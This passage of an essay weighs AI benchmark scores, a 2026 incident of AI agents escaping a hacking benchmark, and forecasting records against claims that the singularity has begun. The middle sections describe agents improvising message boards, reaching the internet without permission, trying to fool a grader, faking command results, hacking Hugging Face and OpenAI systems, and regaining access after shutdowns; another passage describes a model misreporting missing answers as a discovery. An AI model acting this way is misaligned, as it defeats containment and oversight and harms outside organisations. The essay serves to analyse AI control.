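             · · ·   ■ · ■   · · ·
             · · ·   · · ·   · · ·
             · · ·   · ■ ·   · · ·
```

The output is three times as wide and high as the input, and a copy of the whole input replaces each coloured square. The input has coloured squares at the top left, top right and bottom middle, so the copies go there and everything else stays black. The model must then apply the rule to a new grid with the rows ■ · ■, ■ · ■ and ■ ■ ·. This grid has six coloured squares, so the correct answer contains six copies of it, or 36 coloured squares out of 81. One wrong square makes the whole answer wrong. The puzzle needs no specialist knowledge, and solving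 it helps little with the next one, which has a different rule.

The 30.2 percent reported in Live Science comes from ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced in March 2026. It replaces the grids with small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how Astra handled a game called s5i5, in which coloured mechanisms rotate and change length. In its notes, Astra matched each operation to the point on the screen that triggered it, then set out a plan in shorthand: extend the mechanism of colour 8 to length 3, retract colour 10 to length 2, and shorten colour 8 to length 1.

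ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. Its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished. Counting actions shows how much experience a player needed, so an AI that stumbled on the solution after thousands of moves would look less capable than one that understood the game. People can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that each player solved all of them. The baseline leaves out players who gave up or failed.

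The score quoted in the summer was out of date within weeks. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The July figure of 30.2 percent was Claude Opus 5's score, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In early September, Astra reached 99.9 percent. In one run, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even once it could finish the games.

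The 99.9 percent score depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved, and it scored 62.7 percent. It scored 99.9 percent in a harness that uses OpenAI's own method of preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long histories. With that method, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Poor memory therefore seems to have limited its score in the standard harness more than any inability to work out the rules.

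The higher score better shows what Astra can do in practice, because customers will use it with OpenAI's memory system. The lower score is better for comparing companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. Nick Bostrom's complaint that every day is an AI's first day at work applies much less to a model that can keep its reasoning from one move to the next. But these games are short, and keeping a train of thought through one is far easier than learning a job over six months.

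### Exam questions and paid work

Humanity's Last Exam has about 2,500 PhD-level questions in a wide range of subjects, with short, definite answers that a computer can mark. Nobody could do well on the whole exam, because it covers far more fields than any one person studies, so there is no natural human score. A model that gets 65 percent right would almost certainly score higher than any individual and lower than a team with an expert in every field.

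Live Science gave no score for this exam either, but models available that summer had already reached almost 64 percent with tools. In the comparison that OpenAI published with Astra in September, Claude Fable 5 is at 63.8 percent, Claude Opus 5 at 63.6 and the newer Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0. Astra, which had just achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, is last at 57.2. The best score on the exam had risen by little more than a point while the ARC-AGI-3 record more than tripled, so AI progress that summer looks very different depending on which benchmark is used. According to Live Science, experts consider acing the exam a prerequisite for AGI but not a test of AGI in its own right.

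The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI developed with the Center for AI Safety, tests whether AI can do work that clients have paid for. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, and the score is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. The human baseline is 100 percent by definition because the professional's work is the standard, though a second professional would not always match it.

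When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, successfully completed six projects, or 2.5 percent of the total. Scale AI calculated that it had earned $1,720, compared with $143,991 for the freelancers who originally did all the work. The projects Manus completed were worth about $290 each on average, less than half the $600 average for all projects, so it had mostly succeeded on the small jobs.

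By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (The Decoder gives 16.1 percent). In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) put Fable 5.2 at 41.3 percent and both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. Some of that rise came from stronger scaffolding, the software and tools that surround a model when it works as an agent, which the Center for AI Safety gave the mid-2026 models.

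This benchmark is the most relevant of the four to Altman's claim, because clients had paid for the work and because the score is rising fast but is still well below the maximum. However, it covers only self-contained projects that a freelancer can deliver as files. The index doesn't test the ability to decide what needs doing, which is much of a permanent job.

### An employer tests its own work

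Epoch AI tested more of the job by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers six models, including the two that were then tied for first on Epoch's Capabilities Index. A model has to gather the context it needs and use tools, as an employee would. People then grade the result against a rubric of the requirements that Epoch would set for a member of staff. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

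None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although they have roughly equal ratings on the index. Two Claude models did reach the level of an outside contractor when analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would be a serious fault in an AI that had to judge its own research, because it would have no reason to look for a better answer.

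The average score can reach 82 percent without a single pass because the rubric mixes easy and hard requirements. In the October round of the same tests, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about the models it was studying. Even if most of that report was sound, a reader who trusted it would have come away with a false conclusion. Someone with enough expertise to spot the mistake has to check the work, which takes up some of the time the AI saved.

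The "no task" result slightly understates what AI can do, however. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, and the company now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails. The number of tasks removed would be a better sign of progress.

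The 17-point gap also shows that an overall index can hide differences in models' strengths. In September, Lee split Epoch's index into its parts in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Two models with the same average can have very different strengths, so which is better at "real work" depends on the work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, the reverse of Epoch's order, but still called it bad at software engineering.

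Even benchmarks built from professional tasks may not represent a profession well. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from bankers, consultants and lawyers. The benchmark's designers used language models to make some tasks harder, and Epoch could not tell how much this made those tasks differ from ordinary work. A low score on such a benchmark could mean that AI is bad at the job or that the designers left out the easy parts.

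### Does it have to be good at everything?

Seth would not expect any of these scores to settle whether the singularity has begun. He told Live Science that the singularity must "be good at everything and change everything", and that being very good at even many things is not enough. He thinks current models do well at coding and mathematical proofs but much worse at common sense and acting in the physical world.

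There is a good argument for requiring that an AI have no serious weaknesses. If AI can do nine-tenths of what a society needs, then by Amdahl's law the people who do the remaining tenth limit how fast the whole can move, and they keep a say in where it goes. An AI without serious weaknesses would remove that limit.

The best reply is that one half of Seth's criterion can be met without the other, because an AI that was good at research could change everything while remaining weak elsewhere. Anthropic is a small example, since AI has probably helped to double the company's pace even though its models could not meet Epoch's standard on a single task. If AI research kept speeding up, it could eventually produce systems without those weaknesses. Seth's criterion would then be met at the end of the process, whereas Altman's claim was about its beginning.

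Seth could correctly answer that nobody knows whether such a process will finish until it has. That uncertainty is a good reason not to announce a singularity based on mathematics alone, however remarkable the Riemann proof is. But it does not show that a lopsided AI cannot start an intelligence explosion.

"Everything" is also an awkward standard to test. No number of successes can show that an AI meets it, because there is no complete list of human abilities. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do on a computer, which can be checked with a sample of tasks. He judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there and called it "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also found the gaps harder to describe than before, because they are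 no longer simple errors and invented facts. His definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. Mollick and Seth could therefore agree on what Fable 5.2 can do and still disagree about how close it is to being general.

### Is there one ladder?

Riemer and Peter object more fundamentally that "surpass" has no single meaning here. Saying that machines will surpass people assumes that both can be measured on the same scale, and Riemer and Peter believe no such scale exists. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs, learns by acting in the world and cannot avoid asking what it wants from life, while an AI model has no needs and no stake in anything. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so they conclude that asking which is more intelligent "does not compute".

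Benchmark scores support much of this, even in comparisons between AI models. Astra beats Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 by 99.9 percent to 30.2, but loses to it on Humanity's Last Exam by 57.2 to 63.6. Which model ranks as more intelligent therefore depends on how much weight each benchmark is given. Epoch's index does produce a single ranking, but only of AI models, and a score of 174 does not correspond to any level of human intelligence.

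"Surpass" can have a definite meaning even without a single scale of intelligence. We could say that one system surpasses another if it does at least as well at every task and better at some. By this rule, Astra and Opus 5 cannot be ranked, and neither can today's AI and a typical adult, as Riemer and Peter maintain. AI would surpass people if it matched them at the things children find easy and kept its lead in law and coding. I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would surpass people in this sense, and his definition does not require it to have a body or to want anything.

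Riemer and Peter could say that some human abilities, such as comforting a friend, require being a living creature. If so, AI will never surpass people at everything, but it could still surpass them at designing AI.

Their argument also weakens their own verdict that machine intelligence does not yet exceed human intelligence. If "exceeds" has no meaning, nobody can apply that half of their test, so AI has not failed it. The ladder argument is a good reason to distrust any single number for intelligence, but it gives little reason to be confident that the singularity has not begun.

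### What happens after a perfect score

AI now scores at or near the top of several benchmarks that once seemed to require general intelligence, but people still disagree about whether AI is generally intelligent. Astra's best scores on all three versions of ARC-AGI are 95 percent or higher, and AI reached that level on the third version less than six months after its release. Latent Space reports that when OpenAI launched Astra, the company's Greg Brockman declared that AGI was here. ARC Prize, which had tested Astra and called its results a major milestone, said it was not claiming that the model is AGI.

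ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it does not seem to have changed its standard in response to Astra. It also gave reasons unrelated to Astra, namely that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world lacks.

Benchmark designers usually choose a task that people can do and current AI cannot, hoping that only a system with broad abilities could do it. If a model succeeds but is still poor at other things, the task didn't require broad abilities. So a failure on such a benchmark is better evidence than a success. In May 2026, a score of 0.43 percent showed that GPT-5.5 could not learn simple games as people do. Astra's score of 99.9 percent in September showed that it could, but not what else it could learn.

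Training makes successes even harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues compare some AI models to a high-school student who has been coached for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous competition, concluded that how well leading models reason still depends on how much they know about the subject. It warned that this had led to new forms of contamination, which occurs when test material appears in a model's training data. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles has an advantage on the hidden ones even if none of them were in its training data. Astra's record on ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain this way because the games are so varied, but such training may have raised the earlier scores.

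No score on these benchmarks could show that the singularity has begun, partly because most of them stop at 100 percent. A model that barely matches the best professionals and one that is a thousand times better would get the same score on the Remote Labor Index. Epoch's index has no ceiling, but nobody knows what score a model would need before it could design its own successor, or whether any one score would be enough.

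A benchmark also measures what a model can do on a given date, whereas the singularity concerns how AI is changing and what it is doing to the world. Two models could have identical scores on every benchmark even if one took thousands of people ten years to build and the other was built in a week by the model before it. Only the second would be a sign of an intelligence explosion. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for recursive self-improvement directly. Such a benchmark could have a meaningful threshold if it measured how much each model improved on the one that built it, and whether those gains were growing or shrinking.

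## Has AI slipped out of human control?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking benchmark they were taking and broke into another company's systems. Brian Jackson, principal research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such an incident would be a sign of the singularity only if it involved both "escaping the sandbox and losing control of the AI" and an AI that sets "its own goals and intents" and can sustain itself. He said the second part "didn't happen at all".

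These four conditions need to be judged separately. A model might escape its sandbox and still stop when told to, or it might be impossible to stop while doing only the task a person gave it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most its models could do. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks.

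The trouble began two months earlier, in May, when an agent in ordinary training couldn't reach a file it needed and left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. Others found such notes and started adding their own, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages mattered.

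METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main independent account of what came next. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to produce it. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible set up a new message board and asked for ideas. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

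Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and inferred that a grader would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI was not running any such check.

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold useful information about the grader. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in. About 700 took part. They gained administrator-level access to some systems and downloaded private data, including four code repositories.

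Early accounts gave a simpler motive. Willison (2026), writing on his blog the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident, understood that the model had wanted to steal the answers. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest period and found that about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, while about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model sorted the agents by motive, METR had no time to check the results carefully, and the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

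OpenAI did not know about the attack until it was over. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and the company locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It announced the breach three days later. OpenAI then got in touch as a customer to ask whether its data was safe.

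OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July while investigating an alert about a different intrusion, in which agents had taken over part of its own research infrastructure. It stopped the tests, informed Hugging Face and made the incident public the next day.

Jackson's first condition, escape from the sandbox, was clearly met, and not only at OpenAI. According to Live Science, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had broken out of a closed environment during a security evaluation and hacked several outside organisations. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all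 its internal evaluations.

### A failure of ordinary security?

Musk counted the hacking of outside systems among his signs of the singularity. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Live Science that the hacking was "incompetence on both sides" and that sandboxing is routine. He and his colleagues designed a system that lets Britain's National Health Service work on confidential data behind double firewalls, and the country's financial regulator has run trading algorithms in a sandbox for years. Marcus called the break-in a drill. A person at OpenAI had launched it, and he argued that a physical firewall or the usual safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Riemer and Peter blamed a "gross failure of security governance" and objected to saying an agent was "going rogue", because the phrase shifts the blame from OpenAI's engineering to the technology.

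Much of the record supports them. Staff let a suspicious run continue in June, and OpenAI resumed the tests two days after finding that agents had compromised the shared service. The tests also lacked safeguards that mattered. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT.

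Crowcroft underrated the attack, however. He called it "script kiddie automation", meaning the work of unskilled hackers who run other people's tools, and said it had obtained nothing confidential. But according to OpenAI's report, the agents found and used previously unknown flaws and took private code. Crowcroft's comparison with trading algorithms is also weak, because those programs don't search for a way out. A sandbox that holds them could fail against an agent that is good at hacking.

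Marcus's description of a drill fits July better than May. The agent that left the first note was doing a training task that required a protein database file and had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports another case outside a test. When a few staff used a model built for long tasks, it failed in ways that the company's evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. A hundredfold reduction also does not remove the danger when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. It would cut the 700 attackers to seven, and one agent was enough to find the credentials.

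Poor security explains how the agents got out, and it is a good reason not to infer superintelligence from the escape. But it doesn't show that people were in control. Any AI that escapes will do so through some weakness in its containment, and an escape through an ordinary weakness is still a loss of control.

### Whose goals were they?

Jackson argued that the agents had not set their own goals, because they were still trying to complete a task that people had assigned. Riemer and Peter go further, saying that AI agents hold no goals at all. In their account, the goal is text stored outside the model, which the surrounding software feeds back in at every step. Without that software and the prompt, nothing happens inside the model.

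As with their point about frozen weights, they describe the machinery correctly. But their conclusion is hard to reconcile with METR's findings. Each agent was prompted to solve its own task by a specified route, and none was prompted to work with the others. The agents nevertheless divided up the work, appointed owners for shared projects and developed rules for pausing or vetoing a plan. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others, though the goals in their prompts gave them no reason to do so.

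Part of this has less striking explanations. Many of the volunteers had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have and expected the grader to disqualify them, so they had little to lose. Messages from other agents also arrived as text, and METR notes that the agents may have taken them as instructions. Riemer and Peter could reply that the goals still came from outside the model, though from a different source. That reply would not explain why an agent followed a stranger's request over OpenAI's rules, or why the first agent asked for help.

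OpenAI found a likely explanation in the training. It trains its models to collaborate through an official tool, and some had learned to improvise their own channels when the tool was switched off. Training then rewarded the results. Training changes a model's weights, so the tendency to cooperate must have been in the model and not in the prompt. A model does nothing until someone runs it, as Riemer and Peter point out, but what it does then depends on its training as well as on what people ask for.

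The impossible tasks also led the agents to use the board. OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 that no model had solved, which make up only 22 percent of the benchmark. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This supports Jackson, because agents with a legitimate way to pass the test mostly stayed off the board. If they had been pursuing their own aim, the difficulty of the task should have mattered much less.

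So people set the final aim, a pass mark, and the agents chose the steps towards it, including the attack. The agents often recognised that these steps were off limits. One agent's reasoning read, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found only a handful of agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did so. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. Jackson's condition was not met, but an AI that chooses its own methods this freely can do serious harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it.

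An aim that neither the task nor the training rewards could explain would be better evidence of independent goals. Researchers could look for one by cancelling the task, telling the agents that their scores no longer counted, and seeing whether they carried on. METR couldn't run this test on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it, even for its own researchers.

METR's findings about motives are also less certain than its counts of agents and messages. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the report appeared as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, objected to this method and to the terms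 of the investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information and had limited the investigation to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Could the agents sustain themselves?

To keep running without its developer's help, an AI would need a copy of its weights on machines the developer doesn't control and a continuing supply of chips and electricity, whether paid for or stolen. The July agents ran on OpenAI's computers within budgets OpenAI had set. Some even ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

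The project outlasted individual agents, though. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material left by earlier ones and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July, but agents were using new ones two days later. The group could replace lost members and records much as a company does, but only while OpenAI kept launching agents. Jackson was therefore right that this condition was not met.

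### Can people still shut AI off?

The remaining condition is loss of control. Marcus's test is whether people can still turn AI off, and he says they can: "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to." He says greed is the main reason they don't.

The July incident partly supports him. The agents did not resist when Hugging Face revoked their access. One assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models by 23 July, three days after it linked the attack to its agents. But it had missed another version, which it later found and shut down on 29 July.

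But a company can shut off only what it has noticed. Agents stay out of control until people notice, decide what to do and complete the shutdown. The July agents reached the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came eleven days later, on 19 July. Also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

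OpenAI has since shown that it can deliberately pause development. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, its first pause in AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety.

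The September pause is good evidence that OpenAI can stop its own models, but it also suggests that the company contains them rather poorly. It began because a research model had gained limited internet access, two months after the company started tightening its security in response to the break-in.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's new controls. A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Models are trained without internet access, and a job halts automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

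Being able to stop its agents within 35 seconds would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI took eleven days to notice they were loose. The automatic halt is the more important change because it doesn't require a person to notice the problem or decide what to do, though it still depends on what the monitoring can detect.

Agents have already tried to falsify the records that such monitoring might use. METR found that in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied, an agent faked results by appearing to run one command while running another. The fakes METR saw were small, obvious tests meant to fool the grader, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but a monitoring system needs logs that agents cannot alter.

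### Stopping everyone's models

It is less clear who Marcus means by "we" when the aim is to stop all AI models. OpenAI's pauses applied only to OpenAI. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might require such a pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither company was stopping altogether. Anthropic's October disclosure makes its confidence look premature.

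*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI staff in September he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was straining its computing capacity. Turning customers away shows how much money a long shutdown could cost. Greed is only part of why agreement might be difficult. A company might prefer a joint pause to a race but still prefer the race to pausing alone, since its competitors would use the time to overtake it. An agreement would therefore have to include a way to check that everyone had stopped.

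Even a pause by every leading company would leave many models running. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it first tried to use Claude, but Claude's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own hardware. Z.ai had published the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Z.ai has no way to shut down all those copies. Stopping them would require the cooperation of everyone who has one, or control over the chips they run on.

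The result of Marcus's test therefore depends on what people want to shut off. A company can stop models on its own computers once it knows that something is wrong. Nobody has tried to stop all models at once, so the claim that people could do so is a guess. The models would keep running whether people failed to agree on a shutdown or an AI prevented one, but the two cases are different.

### Loss of control without a singularity

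People could lose control of an AI without the singularity having begun. Computer worms, which are not intelligent, have spread beyond their creators' control since the 1980s. An agent no more capable than those of July 2026 could in principle copy itself onto hijacked machines faster than people could remove it. It would have escaped, sustained itself and slipped out of control without designing a better AI. The damage might be severe, but the laboratories would still set the pace of AI research.

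A singularity could happen without loss of control under some definitions but not others. Vinge's definition included losing control. Good's intelligence explosion does not require it, since he allowed for a docile machine. Under his definition, each model could design the next inside a sealed data centre and stop whenever its operators told it to. In Altman's gentle version, people also stay in charge during the change.

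The July break-in is therefore weak evidence for Altman's claim, but a serious warning about AI well short of superintelligence. One of the investigators called it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thought it might be the last. Faster AI progress makes such warnings more urgent because it leaves less time to repair each weakness before a more capable model encounters it. In July, agents found a new way onto the internet one day after OpenAI had finished its repairs and resumed the tests.

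## Can people still predict what comes next, and would they notice?

OpenAI did not foresee what its agents would do in July 2026, and took eleven days to find out. If the singularity is a limit to prediction, as von Neumann and Vinge thought, surprises like this should become more common. Marcus considered that definition and didn't think people had lost the ability to predict what comes next, but he offered no measurement. We could check by looking for the symptoms Vinge expected, or by seeing whether people's forecasts of AI are failing.

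### Vinge's warning signs

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) describes the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still come true. He also described symptoms that people should see as the singularity approached.

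Vinge's prediction closest to everyday life was the automation of "higher and higher level jobs", which would leave truly productive work to an ever smaller elite and cause real technological unemployment. Much of that automation has happened. Agents write most of Anthropic's code, and in November AI helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for 167 years. The unemployment is harder to see. Marcus quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that large employers want to add staff again, some of them because of AI's costs and limitations. The report is evidence of a change in employers' plans and doesn't count jobs, but those plans don't fit the unemployment Vinge described.

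Vinge expected ideas to spread faster too, so that even radical ones soon became ordinary. When he began writing, an idea could take decades to reach the wider culture. In 1993 he put the delay at about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination as he aged. Opinions about AI have moved quickly among the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in nine months the share of them who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38 to 53 percent.

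According to Vinge, science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", and he thought other artists would too. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. AI has made such effects cheaper to produce. The State of AI Report mentions an AI short film, *Thanksgiving Day*, that won a public vote before the cinema chain AMC declined to screen it. But nobody has measured whether artists find the future harder to imagine, so this symptom is weak evidence.

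Vinge also predicted that the singularity would loom larger over human affairs until the idea became commonplace. It has, but Axios' *The singularity is here, again* (June 2023) already described Silicon Valley thinkers as obsessed with it. Fashion alone could make an idea commonplace, and this symptom gives very little indication of timing.

Vinge described a sign that would have counted against a singularity. If machine minds were impossible, or needed far more computing power than people supposed, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s. Engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and nothing would ever "wake up". That hasn't happened, even if Moore's law has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing power were still more than doubling every year in 2026. This is only partial evidence against the levelling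 off Vinge described, because some of the growth comes from buying more chips instead of designing better ones.

Live Science quoted Vinge's view that the event setting off the singularity will probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". He imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been "catatonic" and that the team was only "tweaking some parameters". His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* compared the signs before an abrupt takeoff to those before an avalanche or an earthquake. Seismologists can usually identify a foreshock only after the main earthquake. If Vinge was right, researchers' reports that nothing unusual is happening offer little reassurance. But a surprise isn't evidence of a singularity either. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, surprised OpenAI largely because the company wasn't watching closely enough.

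### Are forecasts of AI getting worse?

Researchers could test this more precisely by collecting forecasts made a fixed time ahead, such as one year, and comparing the errors from year to year. If a limit to prediction is approaching, the errors should grow. If AI is speeding up more than people realise, results should also keep arriving earlier than forecast. Errors in both directions would suggest only that AI is hard to forecast. Early forecasters mostly expected too much. I. J. Good, for example, thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

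In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the questions' subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those were about what AI would be able to do, and the table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened.

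| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3 percent should happen about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone proves little. The fact that AI did better than expected on all four is stronger evidence, although a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all of them. The forecasters expected too much of green energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram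 in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend on each question, and even the group median did not clearly beat it. The program's success is some evidence against a limit to prediction, because extending trends should be the first method to fail at a singularity. But most of the 38 questions were about other subjects, and the institute attributes the program's success partly to how many of the questions involved slow-moving quantities.

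A later survey covered only AI and looked just one year ahead. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered questions about 2025. The table shows some of the results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
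| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

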